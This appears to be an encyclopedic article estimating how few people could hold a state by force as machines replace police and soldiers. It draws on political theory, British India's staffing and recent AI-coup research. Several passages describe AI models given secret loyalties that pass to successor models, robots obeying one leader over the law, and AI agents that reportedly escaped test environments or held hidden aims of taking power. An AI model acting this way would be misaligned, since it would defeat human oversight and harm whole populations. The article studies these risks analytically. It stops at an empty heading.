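# Estimates of the minimal human staff needed to control a state by force

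## What it means to control a state with few people

The minimal human staff needed to control a state by force is the smallest number of people who could keep a population obedient against its will if machines did most of the watching, fighting and repair that rulers have always needed people to do. Estimates of this number are recent and depend on technology that only partly exists. But writers have tried for centuries to explain why subjects, who have always vastly outnumbered their rulers, so seldom prevail over them.

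Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French judge, gave the best-known early answer in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He argued that a chain of people who gain from tyranny keeps a country in bondage. Five or six have the tyrant's ear and share in his plunder. "The six have six hundred who profit under them", and the six hundred put six thousand more in charge of provinces and finances. Beyond them, La Boétie saw a hundred thousand people, even millions, tied to the tyrant through the same chain. He denied that guards and weapons protect a tyrant, and he thought that more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than saved by them.

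La Boétie's numbers are rhetorical, not actual counts. He argues that a tyrant needs only a few people close to him but millions to take part in his rule. A ruler who automated the state would hope to need only the small circle.

Two centuries later Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, made the point about the guards more exactly. He reasoned that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". A Roman emperor could drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion", as a sultan of Egypt had to lead his mamluks, the slave soldiers who kept him in power. Hume used "opinion" to mean the belief that a government is useful, has a right to its power, or upholds property rights. He treated fear as secondary, because nobody would fear a tyrant who had only his own strength.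 One man's "bodily force can reach but a small way", and any power beyond that depends on what people think or presume others think. A guard may detest the emperor and still obey because he expects the other guards to obey.

Hume assumed that force consists of people. Machines have no opinion about a ruler's right to rule, so where they supply the force, his argument applies only to the people still needed to keep them working. The modern estimates address how many people that is and which ones, and some writers think the number could fall to one.

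### Seizing control and holding it

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber: power is the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Control by force is narrower. A ruler controls a state by force when he can obtain obedience despite the population's resistance, by watching people and using or threatening violence. Not everyone has to obey, and on most days the threat of violence is enough. The machines, software and people through which a ruler does this can be called an automated coercive apparatus. The definition includes people because the dispute is about how many of them a ruler still needs.

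Stead and Hobbs also list economic and informational routes to power, such as displacing paid labour or controlling what a population can learn. These fall outside control by force, but they affect how many staff it requires. For example, police have less to do when news of a protest is kept from spreading.

Stead and Hobbs treat acquiring power and entrenching it as separate steps. This distinction matters a great deal for counting staff, because seizing control takes days or weeks, while holding it means keeping a population obedient for years. *Extreme power concentration*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites several historical cases in which a few battalions took over a state, without any technological advantage, by persuading other forces not to intervene. A battalion usually has between a few hundred and a thousand soldiers. In a hypothetical country of 50 million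 people, two thousand soldiers would be one person in every 25,000.

That number is so low because the plotters rely on existing clerks, constables and power-station crews to turn up for work the next morning and keep the country running. Holding control means paying, supervising and replacing those people indefinitely, or finding machines to do their work. A control-room seat that must never be empty also needs cover for 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for illness and holidays. In the invented country, a plan with 1,000 such seats would need at least 4,200 people. Estimates that count posts can therefore differ from estimates that count people by a factor of four or more, even when they describe the same apparatus.

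### Which people count

The apparatus has four functions. Surveillance is finding out who resists or plans to, and the size of past secret police forces gives some idea of how many people this used to take. Enforcement covers arresting, guarding, dispersing and fighting. Maintenance keeps the machines, networks and buildings working. Command means deciding what the apparatus does and giving the orders. Older institutions combined these functions, so one village constable might watch people, arrest them and look after his own equipment. Separating them is useful because machines will probably take them over at different speeds. Software can search a million messages remotely, but a person or robot has to go to a truck to fix its broken axle.

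Within the four functions, the needed staff are all those whose work the apparatus requires, whatever they think of the ruler. The loyal staff are the smaller group among them whose refusal or betrayal could stop the apparatus, so the ruler depends on their willingness. Suppose that in the invented country 10,000 technicians look after cameras and vehicles, and four people control the system through which all orders pass. The needed staff number 10,004, but the loyal staff number only four, because the ruler can replace a single technician who resigns, whereas the apparatus may stop within hours if one of the four changes sides.

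More than four people may have to be loyal, because ten thousand technicians who walk out together can also stop the apparatus, though more slowly. How many must be loyal depends on whether people refuse individually or together, and on how long the ruler can wait for replacements. Most attention has gone to the small group of engineers at the controls, whom Seva Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier call digital praetorians.

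All of these people work inside the apparatus and are its direct staff. The apparatus also depends on upstream labour, the people outside it who make parts and chips and supply fuel and electricity. Many of them may be abroad. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's products made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. A ruler who buys such chips relies on thousands of people whom he does not employ and cannot arrest. This hardly matters for a seizure of power, since the machines already exist and only have to work for a few weeks. Over ten years, however, parts wear out and stocks run down, so a count that omits upstream labour leaves out people the ruler needs.

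### Why the winning coalition is not a headcount

Political science already has a measure of how few supporters a ruler needs, called the winning coalition. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) describes political systems by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is the set of people with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (W) is the smallest set of people whose support the incumbent needs to stay in power. The larger W is, the more weight leaders put on effective public policy, because they cannot give private favours to millions of supporters. In a shorter outline of the theory, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson conclude that leaders who benefit politically from good policy find it harder to stay in office than autocrats do.

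Members of a small coalition tend to stay loyal when the selectorate is much larger than the coalition, because a defector is unlikely to get a place in a rival's coalition. Suppose that in the invented country 10,000 officers and party officials form the selectorate and the ruler needs 100 of them. If a rival picks at random from the 10,000, a member who defects has about a one in a hundred chance of being chosen, so most would rather keep the place they have.

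However, W counts the people whose support a ruler needs, whereas a headcount covers the people who do the work. A ruler with a coalition of 100 might employ half a million police and soldiers, hardly any of whom belong to it. A banker or a clan elder can belong to the coalition without working for the security apparatus. Automation could also affect the two numbers differently. Replacing 400,000 constables with machines would greatly shrink the payroll but might leave the coalition at 100. Replacing the troops of a dozen generals with machines that took orders directly from the ruler could remove all twelve from the coalition, because a general without troops has little to offer a rival. Stead and Hobbs refer to this second change when they write that AI could weaken or displace the ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials who might otherwise mount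 a coup.

Loyal staff and coalition members will often be the same people, but the two roles give them different kinds of leverage. A coalition member can back another leader, while a staff member such as an engineer may be able to stop the machines even without a rival candidate to support.

Estimating a minimal staff from a published value of W is also risky in practice, because the theory is probably least reliable for dictatorships that rest on force. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a review of how well the theory fits autocracies, questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" are useful concepts where no formal institutions govern the transfer of power, or where those institutions have no effect. Such institutions tend to be weakest in dictatorships that rest on force. The review also criticizes how researchers have measured the sizes of the two groups.

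### A small staff on top of a large one

British India has long been the standard example of a few people ruling many. In *A Letter to a Hindu* (1908), Tolstoy asked how thirty thousand rather ordinary people could have enslaved two hundred million. His answer, close to La Boétie's, was that Indians did the work of the courts, the tax offices and the army. He told them that if they stopped, "no one in the world will enslave you".

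Other figures are much smaller than Tolstoy's. According to Ewing, in *Administering India*, the Indian Civil Service, the corps of senior administrators, never had more than 1,200 members. That ceiling is slightly too low, at least for the later years. The Secretary of State for India told Parliament that the service had 427 Indian members and that they made up 33 percent of it (Hansard 1931), which implies a total of nearly 1,300.

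The service could be so small partly because each post held so much authority. Robertson (2026), in *Civil Service Exams and Bureaucrat Performance*, describes a district officer as combining control of the police with magisterial, revenue and general executive powers. Because each officer had so much power, it mattered who was appointed. Robertson finds that famines were up to a third less likely in districts under officers who had entered by competitive examination than under those appointed through patronage, although the result does not hold in all of his data.

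Far more people worked below the district officers. The Imperial Gazetteer of India, the colonial government's reference work, puts the organised civil police at about 145,000 men in 1901 and the village watchmen at about 700,000, or around 700 policemen and watchmen for every member of the Indian Civil Service. A further 20,000 military police served on unsettled frontiers. The British provinces then had roughly 230 million inhabitants, so the same proportions in the invented country of 50 million would give about 260 senior administrators and 184,000 police and watchmen, not counting soldiers.

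Europeans held almost all the controlling posts in the police, and even in 1937 the senior police service had 493 Europeans to 184 Indians, according to Hansard (1937). But the watchman did most of the surveillance. He reported crimes, helped with arrests and watched suspicious persons. According to the Gazetteer, he was expected to know whether a bad character habitually went out on dark nights, which no official in the district capital could have known.

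The British also could not create such knowledge by decree. In an early reform they took the watchmen from the villages and put them under a police officer with twenty to fifty armed men. The Gazetteer calls the result an expensive failure, and in 1814 the East India Company's directors abolished the system everywhere except Bengal. The watchmen had served their villages before British rule, and in much of the country they worked better when they remained village servants.

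The number of Britons who ruled India was about 1,300, 4,000 or 64,000, depending on who is counted. Open Magazine's *The Un-Indian Civil Service* gives 168,000 Britons in India in 1931, of whom 4,000 worked in civil government and 60,000 in the army and police. Tolstoy's thirty thousand is close to the magazine's figure of 31,000 Britons in the country in 1805, of whom 22,000 were soldiers.

India was also easier to control than the ratios alone suggest. About 64 million people lived in states ruled by their own princes. These princes had their own officials, and the British protected them against insurrection in return for a large say in their affairs. The law kept most people from having firearms, and the authorities seldom had to call in troops against riots. Many Indians in government service presumably acted from what Hume called opinion of interest, not because anyone forced them.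 A ruler facing an armed and hostile population, with no princes to share the work, would have needed far more people.

To cut the total in a state like this one, machines would have to replace the constables and watchmen, because senior administrators were a negligible share of the staff. In late 2026 no government can do without such people. AI agents can take on much of an organisation's desk work, but robots are well behind them at physical work in unprepared places. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that junior office jobs will go first, leaving managers who each oversee many AI agents. It also observes that large undertakings still need large workforces, such as the 1.5 million people who run Amazon. The forecasts it cites for when that might end differ widely. Leading AI researchers gave even odds that AI could perform every human task by 2047, but the same odds that every occupation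 would be automated by 2116, while several heads of AI companies expect systems that match people within a few years. The 69-year gap between the researchers' answers to two such similar questions suggests that they had no firm view. They also answered before the AI systems of 2026 existed, so both dates may well be too late.

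## The argument that one person could be enough

If machines could do every job in the coercive apparatus, a ruler might need no staff at all. Several writers have argued that this could become possible. Their argument has five premises:

1. Rulers depend on people because coercion takes labour, and people can refuse to supply it.
2. Machines can do that labour.
3. Governments will give machines those roles.
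4. Someone can make the machines obey one person or a small group.
5. Nobody outside that group can stop the new regime or outlast it.

Hardly anyone disputes that rulers have depended on people so far, and nobody in the debate thinks machines can already do all the work. Most of the disagreement is about how governments, AI companies and their opponents will behave once machines can do it.

### From muskets to robot armies

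The argument grew out of an older thesis that firearms helped to make states democratic, because a ruler who wanted to win wars had to motivate large numbers of ordinary people. The economist Noah Smith (2014) applied this thesis to robots in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. He contrasted the mounted warrior of 1400, who had trained all his life, with the farmer who could shoot him off his horse after two weeks of practice. Smith argued that success in war had depended on large numbers of such people ever since, and that even Stalin and Mao had to win people over to hold power. Autonomous drones would end this dependence once they cost less than infantry at any scale, and a tyranny that relied on them could ignore public opinion. Smith acknowledged that the drones of 2014 were remote-control weapons, but he expected drones to fight on their own within a couple of decades.

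His history is open to dispute. Pikemen and archers were beating mounted knights before 1500, some four centuries before most European men could vote. Athens was a democracy long before guns existed, and its navy relied on skilled rowers from the poorer classes. Perhaps ordinary people gain influence whenever a state needs their willing service, whatever weapon they use. But the argument about robots requires only that soldiers and police who can refuse to serve put some limit on what a ruler can do, not that guns caused democracy.

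In 2016 Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, connected this limit to the theory of the winning coalition in an essay for the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Roff argued that automated surveillance and weapons might let a ruler intimidate the members of his coalition instead of rewarding them, and that he would not have to reward the weapons or worry about losing their support. She therefore expected authoritarian governments to want such weapons for use at home, even if other countries had developed them for war.

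Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, extended the argument to democracies in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. In his account, democracies avoid coups partly because rival factions expect to do better by following the rules, and partly because many of the people a plotter needs would refuse to help. AI could suddenly replace a lot of those people.

A state could also lose this protection without anyone plotting a coup. A security apparatus restrains its government in two ways. The government cannot badly mistreat the apparatus or the part of the population it recruits from, because the apparatus could overthrow the government or stand by while others did. Units and individual officers can also refuse particular orders. AI would weaken both restraints, and governments have ordinary reasons to adopt it, such as lower costs and competition with other states. By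 the time a ruler wanted to misuse the apparatus, the people who might have refused could already be gone.

### How a coup with AI would work

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the most detailed account of the mechanism in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that could control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. They say this is far beyond the AI of 2025, but think it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

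One danger they describe is singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one person or a small group instead of the law or an institution. In one of their scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers as tension rises with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders that could help him stage a coup.

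AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Suppose that the head of an AI company has replaced his engineers with obedient AI. He could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. Eventually, an army could buy weapons that ran on one of these models. Forethought judged in 2025 that building a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because it would take so much technical work. It would become much easier once AI did the work and few people were left to notice.

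A few executives or officials might also have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to design weapons, break into the state's military systems or plan a traditional coup.

One person might gain control of armed machines because they openly obey him as leader, because they secretly obey him as an outsider, or because he hacks them. All three routes require a state to have already deployed autonomous weapons. A plotter could instead build a robot army in secret, but he would need factories that run without workers. In every case, as in past coups, the plotter could succeed with part of the armed forces if he kept the rest from intervening.

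Forethought also argues that a leader who had human supporters at first could later replace all of them with AI, including his closest allies. In La Boétie's terms, he could replace the six as well as the six thousand. That prospect might make the coup harder to start, because a ruler who will soon be able to do without his coalition cannot credibly promise its members that they will keep their privileges. Supporters who foresaw this would have reason to hold back or to insist on keeping some control over the AI themselves, but a leader who needed no supporters to begin with would not face this obstacle.

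Heads of AI companies are among the people Forethought worries about most. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how a state might come to depend on one of them. Countries will need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. When she wrote, the leading companies were within a few months of one another. But if AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability, and the police and the military would have to rely on a single company's systems. If those systems obeyed the chief executive, the government would be in much the same position as one staffed by foreign double agents. The company might also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. Cotra says all this depends on how fast AI improves, because with slower progress a company a few months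 behind would still have comparable systems.

### The labour that people can refuse

Soldiers do not reliably refuse to go along with a coup. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which enough armed men obeyed the plotters or stood aside. But a plotter who needs other people risks being reported by anyone he approaches, a risk he would avoid if he needed only machines.

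A more serious difficulty is that rulers also need people to grow food, run power stations and pay taxes. If a ruler had robot police but human workers, the workers could still hurt him by going on strike. Oil states depend less on the public's work because their governments can live on oil revenue, so they have less reason to please taxpayers. Yet Smith observes that Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran still put a lot of money and effort into preventing rebellion. These governments therefore still depend on guards, even though they need less from the rest of the public.

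Forethought answers that AI could replace striking workers as well as soldiers. If so, the ruler would depend on neither, but the machines would have to run most of an economy and not just a police force. This requirement matters far more for holding power than for seizing it.

### What machines can do so far

Machines cannot yet replace the people in an army. Shulman said in 2024 that his concern did not really apply to existing systems. AI was making soldiers somewhat more effective, he said, but there were no automated forces maintained by robots.

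Machines can do more in 2026, though the situation is not fundamentally different. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Jake Steckler (2026) draws on his experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with American and Ukrainian experts. He finds that the American military mostly uses AI for narrow tasks, such as helping people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools have greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran, but drones still need significant involvement from pilots. So far, AI has allowed each person to do more without removing the need for people.

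Roff expected readers to dismiss her argument as science fiction and argue that every ruler needs a large bureaucracy, whose members want something in return. She replied that nobody has seen an automated system of oppression, so the history of human ones may be a poor guide. Her reply is a fair answer to the objection from history, but it gives no reason to expect that the machines will work.

Forethought does give one, which is cost. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price spread over its working life, and that mass production could bring this below $1. The invented country would have about 184,000 police and watchmen at British India's proportions. If each works 40 hours a week in shifts, about 44,000 are on duty at any time. Filling those posts with robots would cost about $6.9 billion a year at $18 an hour, and less than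 $400 million at $1. Many governments could afford even the larger sum.

The price of a robot is probably not the main obstacle. Forethought says that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. How soon that will happen is mostly a question about robotics and AI research, and political theory is of little help in answering it.

### Handing over the weapons

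Even if robots could do the work, armies might not let them. Steckler argues this in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (October 2026). The American military has over 2 million troops, roughly 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft, hundreds of warships and tens of thousands of vehicles. This equipment generally needs human operators, is physically guarded and has no internet connection. Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders, and was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

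The drones that the military now calls "AI-enabled" also need people on the ground. Someone has to switch on a small drone before its pilot can fly it, and crews load larger attack drones onto catapults. Militaries tend to replace such equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, thirty years after machine guns had made them obsolete, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

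Steckler argues against scenarios in which rogue AI overthrows governments by force, and only some of his points apply to a takeover by people. Keeping a helicopter offline and under guard does little to stop a head of state, who can order the guards to open the hangar. Steckler also says that AI would have to want power and that people would have to be careless enough to hand it over. These requirements offer no protection against a human ruler, who may already want power and may automate his forces deliberately.

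Steckler's points about labour carry over almost unchanged. If a drone needs a crew to launch it, the ruler needs that crew too. If an army takes decades to replace its equipment, he depends for decades on the people who operate the old equipment. The figure of 2 million troops is less useful as an estimate of the staff needed, because the United States maintains those troops largely to project power around the world. A ruler who only wanted to control his own population would not need most of the bases, but he would have to make sure that the 2 million did not intervene against him.

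A ruler could also build a new robot guard instead of slowly replacing old equipment. Cavalry regiments and missile crews were existing institutions with traditions, budgets and political allies, whereas a new guard would start with none of these. Forethought describes a head of state who abuses procurement procedures to build a personal guard of this kind. He could leave the tanks and fighter jets with their human crews and still have a loyal force in the capital, which might be enough to seize power. To hold the country afterwards, he would have to disband the human army or keep it out of politics for as long as it existed.

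War, or the fear of it, could also speed up military use of AI. According to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Pentagon wants to adopt AI at "wartime speed" while Congress is moving more slowly. ARI wants Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in the use of lethal force. Shulman thinks such restraint would be hard to sustain in the long run, because in a world with thousands or millions of robots for every person, an army that did not depend on AI would have nearly disarmed itself.

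Steckler's own research partly supports his opponents. In the August paper, he concludes that a total war against an equal adversary would reduce most of the barriers to military AI but not remove all of them. Mass-producing autonomous drones would require alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives do not yet exist. The military would also have to redesign its doctrine, training and supply chains. Steckler warns that these changes may take longer than the next war allows.

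Armies will probably automate a good deal, but unevenly and with many people still in place, so the most important case for the next several years is a partly automated military. The argument that one person could be enough is weakest there, because a ruler would still need human crews, and human units could oppose him.

### Whose orders the machines would follow

Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. People would push for it to follow the law, especially in the military and government, where many would scrutinise it. Cotra proposes that governments require AI companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. If this worked, the robots would refuse to take part in a coup, as soldiers are supposed to.

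It may be hard to specify what obeying the law means in a constitutional crisis, when it matters most. Shulman mentions crises in Latin America in which the president opposed the congress, the supreme court was divided, and the army ended up choosing between them. A robot army would also have to choose, following principles that somebody had given it in advance. Shulman adds that refusing an illegal order is no use if the machines then let someone reprogram them illegally. But a machine that resists reprogramming is also harder to correct when its principles turn out to be wrong.

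Forethought says that developers design today's military AI only to follow instructions, and rely on human operators to make sure that its use is legal. That is sensible while there are operators, but if an army removed them without changing the software, no part of the system could object to illegal use.

Another objection is that nobody may be able to make advanced AI reliably loyal. In the October essay, Steckler mentions AI agents that escaped their test environments, hacked companies and probed government websites in 2026. An aspiring dictator would have the same trouble as everybody else in getting AI to do what he intends. Forethought replies that he might not realise this. AI with hidden aims could help him seize power, and the coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself. Unreliable AI is therefore a better objection to the claim that one person could hold a state than to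 the claim that one person could seize it.

The one person could be a president rather than a company's chief executive. A reader commenting on Cotra's essay argues that governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, and that the executive branch would then have much control over what the models are trained to value. The number of people needed would still be one. Rules that divide command over the machines could raise that number, if the rules survived a determined attempt to remove them.

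### Resistance from outside

Roff considered the objection that terror rarely works for long and that people eventually rise up. She answered that this depends on the type of regime, its access to free resources and foreign aid, and its technology. She is probably right. A ruler who wants a working economy has reason not to destroy the people who run it, and a hostile population can sabotage mines and power lines faster than guards can protect them. But a ruler who was willing to kill or expel whole communities, and who had machines to do their work, would not face the same restraint. The answer also depends on how much violence the ruler will use, what he wants from the country, and how good his robots are.

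Besides rebels, he would face other governments, rival AI companies and the rest of the armed forces, all of which might have capable AI of their own. Forethought accepts that it would still be hard for a small group to take over a country if everyone had access to the best AI. The claim that nobody could stop the regime therefore relies heavily on a large technological lead, and in mid-2026 no company had one. Cotra would like to require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that such a lead would not matter.

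Outlasting the regime may be easier than defeating it, because a single ruler eventually dies. But Smith thought that robot-enforced tyranny could last forever, and Forethought argues that a coup leader could have AI preserve and pursue his goals far into the future. For that to work, the AI would have to keep the same aims through many generations of replacement models. It would also have to be self-sufficient, with enough machines and industry to maintain itself without human labour. If it still needed people to make its parts, they might stop once the ruler they feared was dead.

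### No staff in principle, few staff in practice

People who argue about the subject often confuse two conclusions that can follow from this. One is that a ruler would in principle need no human staff. The other is that he could manage with a very small staff using machines that exist or will exist soon.

If machines can do all the labour that control requires, including their own repair, and reliably obey one person, it is hard to deny that he could in principle control a state without anyone else's labour. But it is uncertain whether these assumptions will ever all hold at once. Steckler makes the same point about AI takeover: no single obstacle is insurmountable, but the events all have to happen, and their combined probability is low. If each of the four premises about machines and their use had a 70 percent chance of coming true, and they were independent, the chance of all four would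 be 24 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be 66 percent.

However, the premises are not independent. A major war would speed up automation and also reduce scrutiny of whose orders the machines follow. A large lead in AI would make weapons more capable and rivals less able to resist. Forethought likewise expects the mechanisms it describes to reinforce one another. Multiplying the premises' separate probabilities therefore understates the chance that they all hold, though nobody has a sound basis for saying by how much.

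The conclusion about existing machines rests on different evidence, which a reader summarized well in a comment under Roff's essay. Even if riot-control robots still needed a lot of remote supervision by people, their operators could be fewer than the police they replaced, work in a handful of buildings and leave a digital record of everything they did. A few armed loyalists could then keep watch over many unarmed operators. The ruler would still need staff, but he would depend on the loyalty of far fewer people, and none of this requires AI that surpasses human experts.

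Forethought's work gives little support to the more modest conclusion that a dozen people could control a country now, because it assumes AI far more advanced than what existed when it was published. Crews still launch drones by hand, which is a strong objection to that conclusion but not to a claim about what future robots could do.

The invented country illustrates how far apart the two conclusions are. If machines allowed each person to do the work of ten, its 184,000 police and watchmen would become 18,400. To get down to 100, each person would have to do the work of 1,840. Both staff totals leave out the mechanics and technicians the machines would need.

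## Published numbers and what each one counts

Very few people have published a number for the staff a ruler would need. The existing numbers are rough, and several measure something else, such as the size of a ruling group or the chance of a dictatorship. Estimates may be scarce partly because hardly anyone works on the subject. *New 80k problem profile* calls the 80,000 Hours review one of the only write-ups of the overall risk, and a forum overview of the field guesses that perhaps a dozen people work on it full-time. Most of them write about "a small group" without giving a number. Cotra, for instance, explains how one company might overpower a state but does not estimate how many of its employees would have to cooperate.

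### A robot army with the staff of Microsoft and Boeing

The most explicit calculation comes from an online forum debate about whether killer robots endanger democracy. One reader objected that a robot army might need fewer people than a human one, but would still need many to handle logistics, maintenance and programming. Another tried to estimate how many, using the United States as the example.

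This commenter assumed that building a robot army would take as many programmers as Microsoft had employees, and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing had. Microsoft employed 97,811 people at the time and Boeing 171,700, which makes 269,511. The commenter divided this by the 120,022,084 Americans fit for military service and got 0.22 percent. Maintenance and logistics would need more people, but the commenter did not know how many, and simply doubled the figure:

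2 × (97,811 + 171,700) ÷ 120,022,084 ≈ 0.45 percent

The commenter doubled the rounded figure to get 0.44 percent, then called it about 1 in 200. The commenter offered the calculation only to give "some perspective" and doubted that anyone in the discussion could estimate the number accurately.

The main problem with the commenter's estimate is its denominator of 120 million people. One reply objected that the American armed forces have only a few million members, and that 5 percent would be a much better estimate. Even 5 percent looks low, because Steckler puts the American military at just over 2 million troops, and 539,022 workers would equal about 27 percent of that. The commenter answered that the 120 million were the people who might defend the country if a robot army tried to take it over. That reason is coherent, though most of them have no military training and many would presumably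 stay at home.

The ratio is 60 times larger when the denominator is serving troops instead of potential defenders, but the number of workers is 539,022 in both cases. That number, rather than the percentage, measures how many people the ruler needs.

After arriving at 1 in 200 people fit for service, the commenter asked whether "1 in 200 people or so" would be crazy enough to build a robot army for a tyrant. A critic took this to mean 1 in 200 of all Americans and replied that 1.5 million people would never do it. The critic added that they would cost $150 billion a year at a Microsoft salary, and that the whole project would cost trillions. The commenter thanked the critic for the figures. The misreading had nearly tripled the workforce, although no one had added any jobs. At the same salary of $100,000, the original 539,022 workers would cost about $54 billion a year.

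The ratio does little to determine how many staff the invented country of 50 million would need. If 1 in 200 inhabitants had to work on the robots, the country would need 250,000 people. If we instead divide the American workforce by all 300 million Americans, the population the critic's figure implies, the country would need about 90,000. But there is no good reason to scale all of the work by population, since writing a robot's software takes as many programmers in a small country as in a large one. With no scaling, the country would need 539,022 people. The same two payrolls therefore give estimates from half to three times the 184,000 police and watchmen the country would have at British India's proportions.

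### Why payrolls are a weak proxy

Most people at Microsoft and Boeing do work that a robot army would not need, such as selling office software or building airliners, so counting them all makes the estimate too high. But a payroll leaves out suppliers, which makes the estimate too low. Boeing buys its engines from other companies, and a robot manufacturer would probably buy chips, motors and batteries, so the count would miss much of the labour. Nothing in the thread shows which error is bigger.

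The number of people it takes to produce advanced software has also changed since then. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reproduces a comparison of household wealth with the stakes held by the founders and employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. These founders and employees numbered about 5,300 in November 2026, roughly one for every 18 of the 97,811 people on Microsoft's old payroll. Replacing Microsoft with Anthropic reduces the doubled total from 539,022 to 354,000, or about 1 in 340 Americans fit for service. The total falls by only a third because most of the workers were Boeing's. A much smaller total would require factories with far fewer workers. As an absolute count, 5,300 is no better than 97,811, since Anthropic does not build robots and relies on chips that other companies make.

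A payroll figure also means little without an output target and a deadline. Later in the thread, the commenter asked how long the American government would take to build 100 million killer robots. If Boeing's 171,700 employees built them in ten years, the average would be 58 robots a year per employee, counting non-production staff such as accountants. Over a century, it would be about six. The calculation doesn't include the number of robots a ruler needs, so it can't show whether a workforce of this size would be far too large or far too small.

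Some of the programmers and assembly workers who build a robot army could leave once the robots were finished, but the people who fuel, load and repair them would have to stay for as long as the ruler did. Doubling the total was a guess at the number of these support workers, and the participants disagreed about whether a drone needs more of them than a fighter aircraft.

The commenter finally compared the 1 in 200 with the share of sociopaths in the population, given as 1 in 20, and concluded that there would be enough willing workers. This comparison does not help much. A sociopath may be unable to program a robot. More importantly, as another participant pointed out, governments already hire weapons engineers without looking for sociopaths. An elected government could order the robots for ordinary defence and somebody could later take control of them, in which case the builders would have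 helped a tyrant unintentionally. The commenter suggested that the key question might be how many employees would have to know the real purpose, but did not estimate that number.

### Fewer than 25 people

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026) uses a much smaller number, giving a probability of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The forum user nonplus posted it in November from Forethought's newsletter.

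The 23 percent is the probability if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. A reader who put the chance of both happening at 30 percent would get about 7 percent overall, plus whatever chance they saw of so few people taking control some other way.

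The ranges are wide, and nonplus combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can reveal an overlooked step, but it adds no evidence about how likely each step is. The difference between 23 percent and, say, 15 percent probably means little.

Most of the risk that nonplus sees involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 percent, mainly because their own government could notice the danger and stop them. This emphasis differs from Cotra's and is closer to that of the commenter on her essay who expected governments to take over the companies.

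The threshold of 25 is the size of the group that ends up in charge, excluding the people who work for it, so it is not an estimate of the minimal staff. If 20 people in the invented country made every important decision and employed 184,000 police and watchmen, they would fall under the threshold. So would a single ruler whose machines did everything. A committee of 30 would exceed it even with no human employees.

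The estimate also starts from conditions that remove most of the need for staff. If superintelligent AI reliably obeys its controllers, they may need nobody to program it or watch the population. They might still need people for physical work until there were enough robots, but the headline estimate does not include how many or for how long. If an autocracy wins the race, its ruler would start with an existing army, police force and bureaucracy. A tiny group could be in charge from the first day while the staff took decades to shrink, or never shrank much.

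The 25 also does not refer to a single country. Forethought distinguishes seizing a country from taking over the world, and suggests that the best way to take over the world might be to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI. Anyone who tried this would need enough people or machines to deal with foreign armies as well as their own population.

Other forum estimates are probabilities without headcounts. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the chance that current trends lead by default to a stable autocracy at more than 50 percent, and presents a simulation in which the opportunity to intervene ends around 2027. The post's author expects parts of it to be wrong. The estimate of more than 50 percent does not conflict with the 23 percent, because a stable autocracy could have a ruling party of thousands and a security service of millions.

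The same commenter in the killer-robot thread also estimated the risk that a American president would misuse a robot army. The commenter supposed that each presidential election has a 5 percent chance of producing such a leader, and added these chances over the rest of a lifetime to get 62.5 percent. Adding them overstates the risk, because the chance of at least one such leader in the same twelve and a half elections is about 47 percent. On the commenter's own assumptions, the risk is therefore slightly below even odds, not above them as the commenter claimed.

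### The "minimum viable coalition"

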